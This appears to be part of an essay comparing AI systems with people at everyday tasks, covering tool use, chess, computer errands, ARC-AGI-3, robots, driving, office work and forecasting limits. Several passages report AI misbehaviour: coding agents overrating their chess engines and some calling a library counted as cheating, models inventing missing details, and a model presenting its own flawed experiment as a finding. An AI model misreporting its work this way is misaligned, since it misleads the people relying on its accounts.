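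According to the reply, general intelligence does not include every skill, but the gaps are temporary. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how reliably and quickly a system can get a missing skill.

### A request for directions

AI agents already borrow skills by calling tools. A language model only produces text, so developers run it inside a program that operates the tools. They also give the model a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it requires. Suppose a father asks an agent when he should leave to reach his daughter's school by 3:15. To answer, the agent has to complete six steps.

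1. Notice the need. The model may have read a lot about the town, but nothing in its training covers this afternoon's traffic.
2. Choose the tool. The list might include a calendar, a web search and a route planner, and the agent should pick the planner.
3. Write the request. The model writes the planner's name, the starting point, the destination and the arrival time. If the father hasn't said where he is, it should ask him.
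4. Receive the answer. The surrounding program sends the request to the planner and adds the reply, such as a list of roads and "22 minutes", to the text the model is working from.
5. Interpret the answer. Twenty-two minutes before 3:15 is 2:53, and he will need a few more minutes to park.
6. Check it. If the town has two schools called St Mary's, the route should end at the right one.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an agent can write its request to a tool. Agents usually use JSON, a standard format for structured text, but a model that can program can write a short script that makes several calls at once. With either method, even a perfect planner doesn't guarantee that the father will be on time.

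### How reliable is a borrowed skill?

Let n be the chance that the agent notices it needs the tool, d its success rate when it uses the tool, and q its success rate when it does not. Its overall success rate is then:

n × d + (1 − n) × q

Suppose the agent notices that it needs the planner 90% of the time, succeeds 98% of the time with it, and succeeds 40% of the time by guessing without it. Overall it succeeds 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 92.2% of the time. A neighbour who has done the school run for years succeeds 95% of the time, so the agent is more reliable than she is when it uses the planner but less reliable overall.

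| Case | n | d | q | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 92.2% |
| Notices the need more often | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 95.1% |
| Guesses better without the tool | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 96.2% |
| Always uses a worse tool | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 94.0% |

With the original d and q, the agent has to notice the need for the planner about 95% of the time to match the neighbour. An agent that is good at guessing routes can forget the planner more often and still match the neighbour.

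The figure for d covers everything after the first step. If the agent gets the choice, the request, the delivery and the interpretation each right 99% of the time, and the planner is right as often, d is only about 95% (0.99⁵). This assumes that the errors are unrelated and that nobody catches them. Checking can raise d, because an agent that notices it has the wrong St Mary's can try again.

Developers can easily fix this problem for familiar kinds of task. If they expect people to ask for directions, they can make the agent call the planner every time, which sets n to 1 and raises the overall rate to 98%. But such a rule covers only the tasks somebody anticipated, and Byrnes was describing a system that could also handle tasks nobody had anticipated.

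### How well models use tools

Some models often fail to notice that they need a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small open models attempt each of a set of arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator. They counted a model as needing the calculator for any problem it got wrong at least once. When they offered the calculator, one model used it on 76% of the problems where it needed it, and the other three on only 25 to 30%. The first model also used it on 45% of the problems it could reliably solve alone. If the father's agent had an n of 0.76, it would succeed only 84% of the time.

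Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that six open models overused tools more than they neglected them. One model made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks that most models could do without tools. When told to use tools sparingly, the models also dropped calls they needed. But in both studies, the researchers could often predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed a tool. Sun and colleagues used this signal to steer the models, which cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. So developers may be able to improve n without making the model more capable at the task itself.

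Those models are much weaker than the best current ones. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, in which the researchers sometimes withheld a tool or a detail that the agent needed. When a detail was missing, Gemini asked for it in 85% of conversations and GPT-5.4 in 44%. When a tool was missing, each refused the request in about two thirds of conversations. Some models trained heavily for tool use tended to make up a missing detail instead of asking for it. The benchmark's usual score often didn't reflect this, because the user supplied the detail a turn later and the final result was correct. Outside the test, that correction may come too late, for example if a father has already set off from the wrong place.

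Patel and colleagues tested whether 14 models could choose the right functions and fill in the right details for 309 requests. When the models wrote JSON, they succeeded on 67 to 86% of the requests. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 82%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, scored 72%, though Sol reached 83% when it wrote scripts instead. The scoring compares each answer with an expected text, so it may have marked some sensible answers as wrong. Agents also tend to favor certain tools. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that about a third of its public tasks call mainly for software with windows and buttons, but agents mostly typed commands instead.

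A tool doesn't help if the model misreads its output. In *PRIOR* (2026), a study of training methods, a model correctly used 42% of successful program outputs on one set of visual mathematics problems before a change in training, and 71% after it. Even after the change, only about 36% of its calls on those problems had both a suitable tool and suitable details. Making suitable calls and using the outputs correctly can therefore improve at very different rates.

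Models seem particularly weak at checking what their tools return. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web and altered the results to contain a plausible wrong answer. The models passed on the wrong answer 68% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after seeing the altered results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, passed on wrong answers about half the time on a smaller set of questions. Telling models to verify what tools returned helped, and did little harm when the tools were right.

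The newest models do well when the tools work. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) tested 27 models on 191 long tasks, such as checking an expense claim against receipts and company rules. GPT-6 Astra completed 93% of the routine tasks and 65% of those that required it to work out an approach. In its successful runs, 82% of its tool calls on routine tasks helped produce new evidence, compared with 52% on the harder tasks. The rest were errors, repeats or calls that the researchers could not connect to the solution, although some may have been useful exploration. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed as many of the harder tasks as Astra but averaged 62 calls on them, compared with Astra's 26.

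These results are only indirect evidence about directions from a live map service. Patel and colleagues' functions record a request without contacting any outside service, and Zhao and colleagues used simulated tools. Yang and colleagues' agents searched the real web, and they passed on wrong answers more often when the true answer was the kind that changes quickly. Traffic changes within minutes, so an agent would know little that could help it catch a route planner's mistake.

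### Chess with and without an engine

Chess can be used to compare all three ways to get a skill, because strong engines are free to download and ratings measure strength fairly precisely.

Language models are mediocre chess players by expert standards. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast online games. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score on average about 5 points in 100 games against that grandmaster. It would still beat most people who play chess for fun, and newer models may be stronger.

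A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it plays chess. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models played chess against one another without tools, and a model lost the game if it proposed four illegal moves in a row. OpenAI's o3 was rated 1009, while Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, was rated 236. These ratings only rank the models against one another, so they can't be compared with human ratings.

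An engine should remove the weakness completely. The developers of Stockfish describe it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and an agent that plays whatever Stockfish recommends is as strong as Stockfish. But the agent has to consult it correctly on every move. If it does so 99% of the time, it gets through a 40-move game without a slip only about two times in three. A single bad slip can lose a queen, though many slips would do little harm because Stockfish can recover from a mediocre move.

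Bhaskar and colleagues tried a closer connection, wiring the internal layers of an engine's neural network into a small language model so that the model could use the network's analysis as it wrote. The network plays at a nearly superhuman level by itself, but the combined system at first recommended weak and even illegal moves. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of further training, as the language model learned to interpret the network's analysis.

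A language model can also learn to play well without an engine's help during the game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports that a Llama model reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess, which would make it stronger than about 90% of grandmasters. So the low ratings of general models are not due to a fixed limit on what language models can learn. But researchers had to choose chess as the skill and train the model for it.

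The remaining option is to build a chess engine. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it fairly easy, with modern computers, to write a program that plays much better than Carlsen. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to write engines in 17 programming languages, without giving them any chess knowledge. The agents produced a working engine in every language. In the common languages, a first version typically took a few prompts and cost an estimated $2 to $30. The best engines reached ratings of about 1900 to 2100, far below Stockfish.

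A few agents called an existing chess library instead of writing an engine. The researchers counted this as cheating, though Byrnes's general AI would do much the same. More seriously, the agents overrated their own engines, typically by 200 to 1,100 points, because they played too few test games and played them too fast. An agent that overrates its work is likely to stop improving it too early.

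With a person in charge of testing, the result can be much stronger. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes an engine whose code Claude wrote in about a week. Hogarth estimated its rating at 3200 from 640 games against engines with published ratings. Even allowing for the uncertainty in comparing engine and human ratings, it would almost certainly beat any human. Claude contributed most of the technical ideas. Hogarth set the goals, ran the training and testing at home, and judged which changes were real improvements.

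So a current model can help to build a tool far better than itself at a particular task, which is strong evidence for Byrnes's reply. Building the tool still takes time, so someone who needs a good chess move in the next minute must already have the engine. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a final training run of two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. The resulting program was rated 3251 when it could search 100,000 positions per move, but only about 2400 when it could search 64.

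### When borrowing does not help

Skills for many everyday tasks are harder to borrow or build than skill at chess. No one can download a program that settles an overtired four-year-old, so a system without the skill would have to build one. The coding agents misjudged their engines even though they could play any number of test games, and bedtimes cannot be repeated like chess games. By the time the system found out whether a new approach worked, the child might be older and want something different.

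When a task is brief and unimportant, using a tool may not be worth the delay, for a machine or a person. If using a tool raises the chance of picking the cheaper of two tins from 80% to 100%, and the tins differ by 10p, it saves only 2p on average. But a superintelligence might call other software within milliseconds, so this limit matters mostly when the tool is slow, for example when a person has to answer a question or a part has to arrive by post.

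Software cannot smell whether the milk is off. A system could order a sensor that can, and for many tasks this would be a cheap and complete solution, but until the sensor arrives, a person who can smell does better. The system may also lack local knowledge, such as the mother-in-law's dislike of coriander. It could ask the father, which is much like calling a slow tool, but GPT-5.4 often failed to ask when a detail was missing.

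A system without arms could hire people. Byrnes imagines von Neumann hiring technicians to build his robot, and a superintelligence could similarly hire a cleaner to tidy the bedroom. But this would not make the system better than humans at tidying, because a human would have done the tidying.

### One superintelligence or many services?

If a system does most things by calling specialists, it is unclear whether the superintelligence is the system or the whole collection. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the collection might exist without any single superintelligent agent. In Alexander's summary of the report (*Book Review*, 2019), a future translation service might handle multilingual puns better than any human translator but do nothing except translate. Other services might design cars or run election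 campaigns, each far better than people could. The human body has to run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, and Drexler expected them to divide thinking among separate systems too.

Developers have only partly followed this path. In 2019 Alexander wrote that there was no reason to build a single AI that both translated languages and played Go. Language models now translate, program and play passable chess. But specialised chess engines are still far stronger, and a sensible agent would use one. General models and specialised services may well therefore develop together.

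Somebody has to decide which service to use. A parent with fifty superhuman services still has to realise that a child's cough calls for the medical service, and that the meal planner needs this information too. If an AI coordinator makes these decisions, it and the services could together do better than people at nearly everything. Richards compared this arrangement to a society where some people specialise in art and others in science, and wondered whether it should count as AGI. Byrnes answered that it absolutely should, as long as the system can also find or build new tools when the existing ones are not enough.

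Most definitions of superintelligence support Byrnes, because they are based on a system's performance and not on how many parts it has. Genewein and colleagues set the human standard at tens of thousands of coordinated experts, so it would be odd to require the machine to be a single model. But the collection has to meet the definition as a whole. If the coordinator fails to use the route planner one time in ten, the father's neighbour may still be better at the school run, however good the planner is.

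Drexler thought that broad reasoning across many domains could itself be a service. Alexander was less sure how developers would train such a service, since some problems have few past examples to learn from, and people solve them with common sense drawn from thousands of other domains. A household coordinator would often meet such problems. If a child refuses to get into the car, for example, the coordinator would have to work out whether she is ill, frightened or uncomfortable in her clothes before choosing a service to help.

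## How current AI systems do at everyday tasks

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions the proof while discussing a set of small puzzle games that ordinary people can work out for themselves. The best model scored 81.2% on the standard version of those games, where 100% is the human standard.

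*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that it is very strong at some things and weak at others. Mowshowitz recommends the model for difficult, complex or long tasks. For "a thousand household uses", he expects it to be no better than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

People still do better than machines at some ordinary tasks, but the number of these tasks keeps shrinking, and a gap that researchers measure may close within months.

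### Errands on a computer

People now usually use a computer to pay a bill, change a booking or find old photos. The OSWorld-Verified benchmark tests how well AI agents can do tasks on a working desktop with real software. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the benchmark's 369 tasks involve files, spreadsheets, creative programs and settings, and that humans score 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2%.

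AI agents finish more of these tasks than people do, though the size of the lead is uncertain. The human score comes from the first version of the benchmark, in 2024. The developers fixed more than 300 bugs when they rebuilt it in July 2025, and people might score higher on the repaired tasks. The human testers were also using an unfamiliar machine, so they lacked knowledge they would have on their own computers, such as where they had saved their photos.

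OSWorld 2.0 sets longer tasks than the earlier version. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI gives no human score, so these figures show how fast agents are improving but not whether they are better than people.

They also include partial credit. Suppose a father asks an agent to book train tickets, add the trip to his calendar and email his mother the arrival time. If the agent does the first two correctly but emails the wrong time, it might earn two thirds of the marks, even though his mother would go to the station at the wrong hour.

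The difference is large in practice. A leaderboard kept by Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but only 41.7% under strict marking. If strict marking counts only the tasks that an agent completes in full, then Fable failed 58.3% of the tasks and still earned about 62% of the marks on those:

(77.9 − 41.7) / 58.3 ≈ 0.62

Another agent on the list, Simular's Sai, scored 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without, so it also earned about 62% of the marks on the tasks it failed. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run, so Fable's score can't be compared directly with Astra's. But both agents usually got well into a task before something went wrong. People do this too, and might also score much lower without partial credit.

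An agent running errands also has to avoid doing damage, such as deleting the wrong folder. On a set of computer tasks that OpenAI uses to provoke misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved 2.4% of the time and Sol 22.0%. OpenAI also says that Astra is better than earlier models at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome, and at making a sensible assumption when it could not. GPT-5.4 had often failed to ask. These are a company's claims about its own product, but knowing when to ask is important for errands because most people leave out details when they give instructions.

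AI systems have done worse at errands that involve money. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some things below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. Although running a shop takes some training, a person needs none to refuse to sell a £3 item for £2. Anthropic later reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped making losses.

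In December 2026 the site that published Faisal's article also reported that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that all 15 had lost money. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 77 hours is just over three days, and many businesses run by people lose money in their first three days. A fair test would compare the agents with people given the same starting money and the same amount of time.

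### Games without instructions

The puzzle games in Faisal's article make up ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. A player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might press a button, see a blue block move and stop at a grey line, and guess that the block has to get round the line to reach something on the other side.

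This is closer to everyday life than most AI tests. A guest works out how to use an unfamiliar shower in much the same way.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the foundation set the human standard. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level of each game is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. People can solve all the games, though no one person necessarily solved them all. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the median for that level. If the median is 40 actions and a system takes 80, it loses marks even though it completed the level.

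The best models improved very quickly.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

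The two setups differ in what a model retains between moves in a game. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. A person playing under the standard setup would forget her train of thought after every move and have to reconstruct it from her notes.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that Sol's low score on the benchmark puzzled OpenAI's staff in July, because Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The low score was partly due to the setup. With the two memory settings switched on, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

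The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a truly general system should manage with its own notes. ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run programs. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find a way through, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols. The human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

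In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Once a leading model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even on games they solved. The median is not a very high bar, since half of the people who completed a level did at least as well. A keen player may still use fewer actions than Astra on many levels.

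People were much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. To match $13 a game, that run would have needed to cover almost 1,500 games, many more than the benchmark contains. But this advantage may not last long either. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56% on a public leaderboard, using a freely available model that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours with no internet connection. That leaderboard uses different games, so the score isn't strictly comparable with those in the table.

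ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite end, so a trick that opens a door once will open it every time. Everyday life mostly lacks both, and a song that calmed a child on Monday may annoy her on Tuesday. A perfect score also doesn't make a model reliable at other tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported Astra's 100% alongside users' complaints about its failures.

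Models have also become much better at reading images. In one test in OpenAI's announcement, models transcribe printed scores of string quartets. Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 in summer, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 in September. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded computer screen, the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. OpenAI gives no human results for either test.

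### Housework

Moravec's paradox, which LeCun used in his argument against general intelligence, is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts like adults, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move.

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' ability to see, grasp and keep their balance. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not very good at it. We think algebra is harder than picking up a sock because we notice the effort it takes, while the brain handles the sock without our being aware of it.

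Picking up a sock is still a hard problem. The sock may be half under the bed and the same colour as the carpet, and it changes shape when anyone touches it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that finding the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, and that grasping with five fingers requires intelligence. If they are right, the "cognitive domains" in the definition of superintelligence include more of housework than they first appear to. A superintelligence would need to be good at working out where the sock is and how to grip it, even if the definition doesn't require it to have a hand.

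The evolutionary explanation has a weakness, though, because the age of a skill does not reliably predict how long people will stay ahead of machines. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay on the uneven abilities of AI, notes that machines have steadily matched or passed people at several skills that evolution rewarded, including recognising faces, producing language and working out what other people are thinking.

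Another explanation is that developers lack the data to train robots. Language models could learn from text that already existed, but nobody had recorded what people feel with their fingers when they fold a towel. If missing data is the main problem, robots could improve suddenly once developers have recorded enough of it, whereas they will probably improve slowly if housework is hard because the skills it requires took so long to evolve.

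Developers often collect these recordings by having a person steer the robot by remote control. This makes demonstrations difficult to judge, because a robot that appears to fold a shirt by itself may be controlled by a person. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, and said that its staff could guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

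Suppose a robot is given 100 chores and 90 get done, but a human operator took over for 40 of them and completed all 40. The owner may not care who did the work, but only the 50 chores the robot finished by itself are evidence of what machines can do.

A robot can be useful even if it is slow. If it takes twenty minutes to load a dishwasher that its owner could load in five, it is worse at the task, but she can read while it works. She might reasonably buy it anyway, just as people buy dishwashers that clean pans badly.

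### Driving

Driving is the physical everyday task with the best evidence of how well AI performs, because companies such as Waymo run driverless taxis and crashes leave records.

The basic way to compare driverless cars with human drivers is by crashes per million miles, but this is easy to get wrong. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so researchers have to compare driverless taxis with people driving in the same places. They also have to allow for crashes that people never report. Suppose human drivers have four minor crashes per million miles but report only two to the police, while a taxi company has three and reports them all. The records would show the taxis crashing 50% more often than people, when they actually crash 25% less often. Serious crashes give a more reliable comparison because few go unreported, but they are so rare that it takes tens of millions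 of miles to collect enough of them.

In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison based on 56.7 million driverless miles in four American cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The company was assessing its own cars, but differences this large are hard to explain by the choice of method.

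The human crash rate is an average that includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Sober, careful drivers have a lower rate, so the results don't show that the cars are safer than the best drivers. They do make it very likely that replacing a random driver with one of these cars would prevent injuries.

Crash rates also don't measure every part of driving. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and held up traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and that the power cut produced too many requests at once. Most human drivers got home that evening by watching one another and taking turns. A stationary car rarely injures anyone, so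 crash rates hardly reflect this kind of failure.

A driverless taxi is also a narrow system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that it could not make a legal chess move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera.

### One office's own work

Benchmark scores can make AI systems look more useful than they are, because the tasks have to be easy to mark and developers may train their models for them. The research group Epoch AI therefore tried models on the work its own staff do. This work requires training, so it isn't everyday work in that sense, but it has some things in common with running a household, such as finding out what is wanted, looking up what happened last time and noticing when something has gone wrong.

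*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's attempts to automate its own work. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. Epoch then put together a larger collection of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff scored the results against a list of what they would expect from a human colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

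This does not mean the models can do 65% of the work, since they may have met the easier requirements. Every result would have gone back for revision if a person had handed it in. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models. In another task, Fable had many examples of Epoch's style when it designed a graphic, but it included far too much information. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart from the same request.

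Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

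The staff standard is demanding, and a human colleague's first draft might not always meet it either. Some of the gap has already closed. Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Judging by the best result or the worst

*On Jaggedness* suggests that people disagree about AI partly because some judge it by its best results, which keep improving, and others by its worst. The first group sees rapid progress, while the second sees very little because every model so far has made basic mistakes at something.

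Whether a system's best or worst attempts matter more depends on the task. Someone looking for a mathematical proof needs only one success, because a wrong attempt does little harm and a correct one settles the question. A parent who leaves a child with a babysitter cares much more about the worst evening than the best.

A system's worst results are a poor measure of its overall capability. If its abilities are very uneven, most of them will be far above the human level by the time the weakest reaches it, so anyone who waits for a model to stop making silly mistakes before taking it seriously will have waited too long.

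A weak skill also matters less when a person can take over that part of the task. The essay illustrates this with a simple model in which the chance of success at a whole job is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a family dinner has three steps, with the following chances of success.

| | Planning | Shopping | Cooking | Whole dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 19% |
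| Person alone | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 65% |
| Whichever is better at each step | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 85% |

The system is better than the person at two of the three steps, planning and shopping, but much worse at producing a dinner. If it does those two steps and the person cooks, they do better together than either would alone. This works because making dinner can be divided into separate steps. Bathing a toddler can't be split up this way, because whoever is holding the child also has to watch the water, keep the shampoo out of her eyes and stop her from drinking it. *On Jaggedness* predicts smaller gains from AI in jobs like this, where the parts a machine does well are hard to separate from the parts it does badly.

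Evidence from 2026 clearly shows that AI abilities are currently uneven, but it is much harder to predict how long any particular weakness will last. In March, ARC-AGI-3 looked like a good example of something that people found easy and machines could not do. Six months later, it no longer supported the claim that humans had a lasting advantage.

These failures can't show that a superintelligence would have the same weaknesses, because none of the systems that failed is a superintelligence. The speed of progress doesn't show that it would have no weaknesses, either. AI systems quickly beat ARC-AGI-3, but it has fixed rules and a clear goal, like chess and route planning. Epoch's tasks are less clearly defined, and the models failed all of them in February and nearly all of them in November, though their work was much better by then.

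People may outperform AI longest at tasks that do not seem to take the most intelligence. *On Jaggedness* describes a hypothetical AI that could repeat Einstein's discoveries of 1905 using only what physicists knew in 1904, but could not sell business software as well as the best human salesperson.

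## Tasks where more ability brings little or no gain

No system, however capable, can do better than a person who already does a task as well as possible. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom, or room to improve on human performance, in the areas that matter, but she considers the question open. She describes three kinds of task that seem to have little headroom: tasks people already do almost perfectly, tasks from which they already get most of the available value, and tasks where further improvement soon becomes impossibly hard.

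### Tic-tac-toe and table-laying

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. A player who makes no mistakes can always avoid losing, so even a superintelligence could at best draw against such an opponent.

A superintelligent system might do slightly better than most adults at noughts and crosses against a weak opponent. Only one of the eight possible replies to a corner opening is safe, compared with four for a centre opening, so a six-year-old who replies at random to a corner opening will usually lose. But an adult can learn this trick in a minute.

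Grace gives fork design as an example of a task with little value left to gain. Most of a fork's value comes from having prongs on a handle. If today's forks are 95% as good as forks can be, a perfect one would be only about 5% better (100/95 ≈ 1.05). Similarly, once everyone at a table has cutlery, a glass and enough room, there is little left to improve, and laying the table faster doesn't help if the food isn't ready.

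A high success rate can still leave room for improvement, though. Suppose a woman remembers to lock her front door on 98% of days, and a system would lock it on 99.9%. The system's success rate is only about 2% higher, but she leaves the door unlocked about seven times a year, while the system would do so about once in three years.

Headroom is also measured from the best human performance, which few people reach when they are tired. A system that boils rice no better than the best human could still do it better than the person cooking on a given night.

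### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

Some tasks leave little room for improvement because they are too hard for anyone. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, use the example of chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The weather is the classic case. No instrument measures it with perfect precision, so every forecast starts with some error, and that error grows.

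Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.125°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 4°C. After t days, the error is:

0.125 × 2^(t/2)

The error reaches 4°C after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Each extra day requires cutting the starting error by about 29%.

| Useful length of forecast | Largest starting error | Improvement in measurement needed |
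|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.125°C | None |
| 12 days | 0.0625°C | 2 times |
| 20 days | 0.0039°C | 32 times |
| 30 days | 0.00012°C | 1,024 times |

Halving the starting error probably helps less in the real atmosphere, because very small errors grow faster than larger ones. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. If the first halving extends the forecast by two days, the second by one day, the third by half a day, and so on, the total gain can never exceed four days.

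Forecasters usually put the limit for useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. It also cites a 2019 estimate that a tenfold cut in today's errors in forecasts' starting conditions would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

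In 2022 Grace thought AI probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than humans, who already had supercomputers to help them. AI models now learn to forecast from about 40 years of weather records, and they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Others had doubted that a program could learn to forecast from past weather at all. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records.

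AI weather models have only modestly extended how far ahead forecasts are useful. The US weather agency, NOAA (2025), reported in December that its AI ensemble (a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes) extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours. In the same announcement, NOAA called the ensemble's skill "comparable" to that of the physics-based ensemble.

Results on AI weather forecasting from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) are mixed. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, reports that ECMWF's AI ensemble was up to 25% better than its physics-based one for upper-air conditions, and also better for temperature near the ground, but worse for surface wind. By contrast, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found the physics-based ensemble substantially better at every range examined, although statistical correction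 removed much of the difference. Physics-based forecasts also did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in a study described in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026).

Beyond two weeks, forecasters can predict little more than a change in the odds. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces an experimental AI model that matches the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. At the end of November, the model predicted that Christmas week would be about 1°C warmer than normal across most of Europe. An energy company may be interested in that forecast, but a family can't use it to decide whether to go for a walk on Boxing Day.

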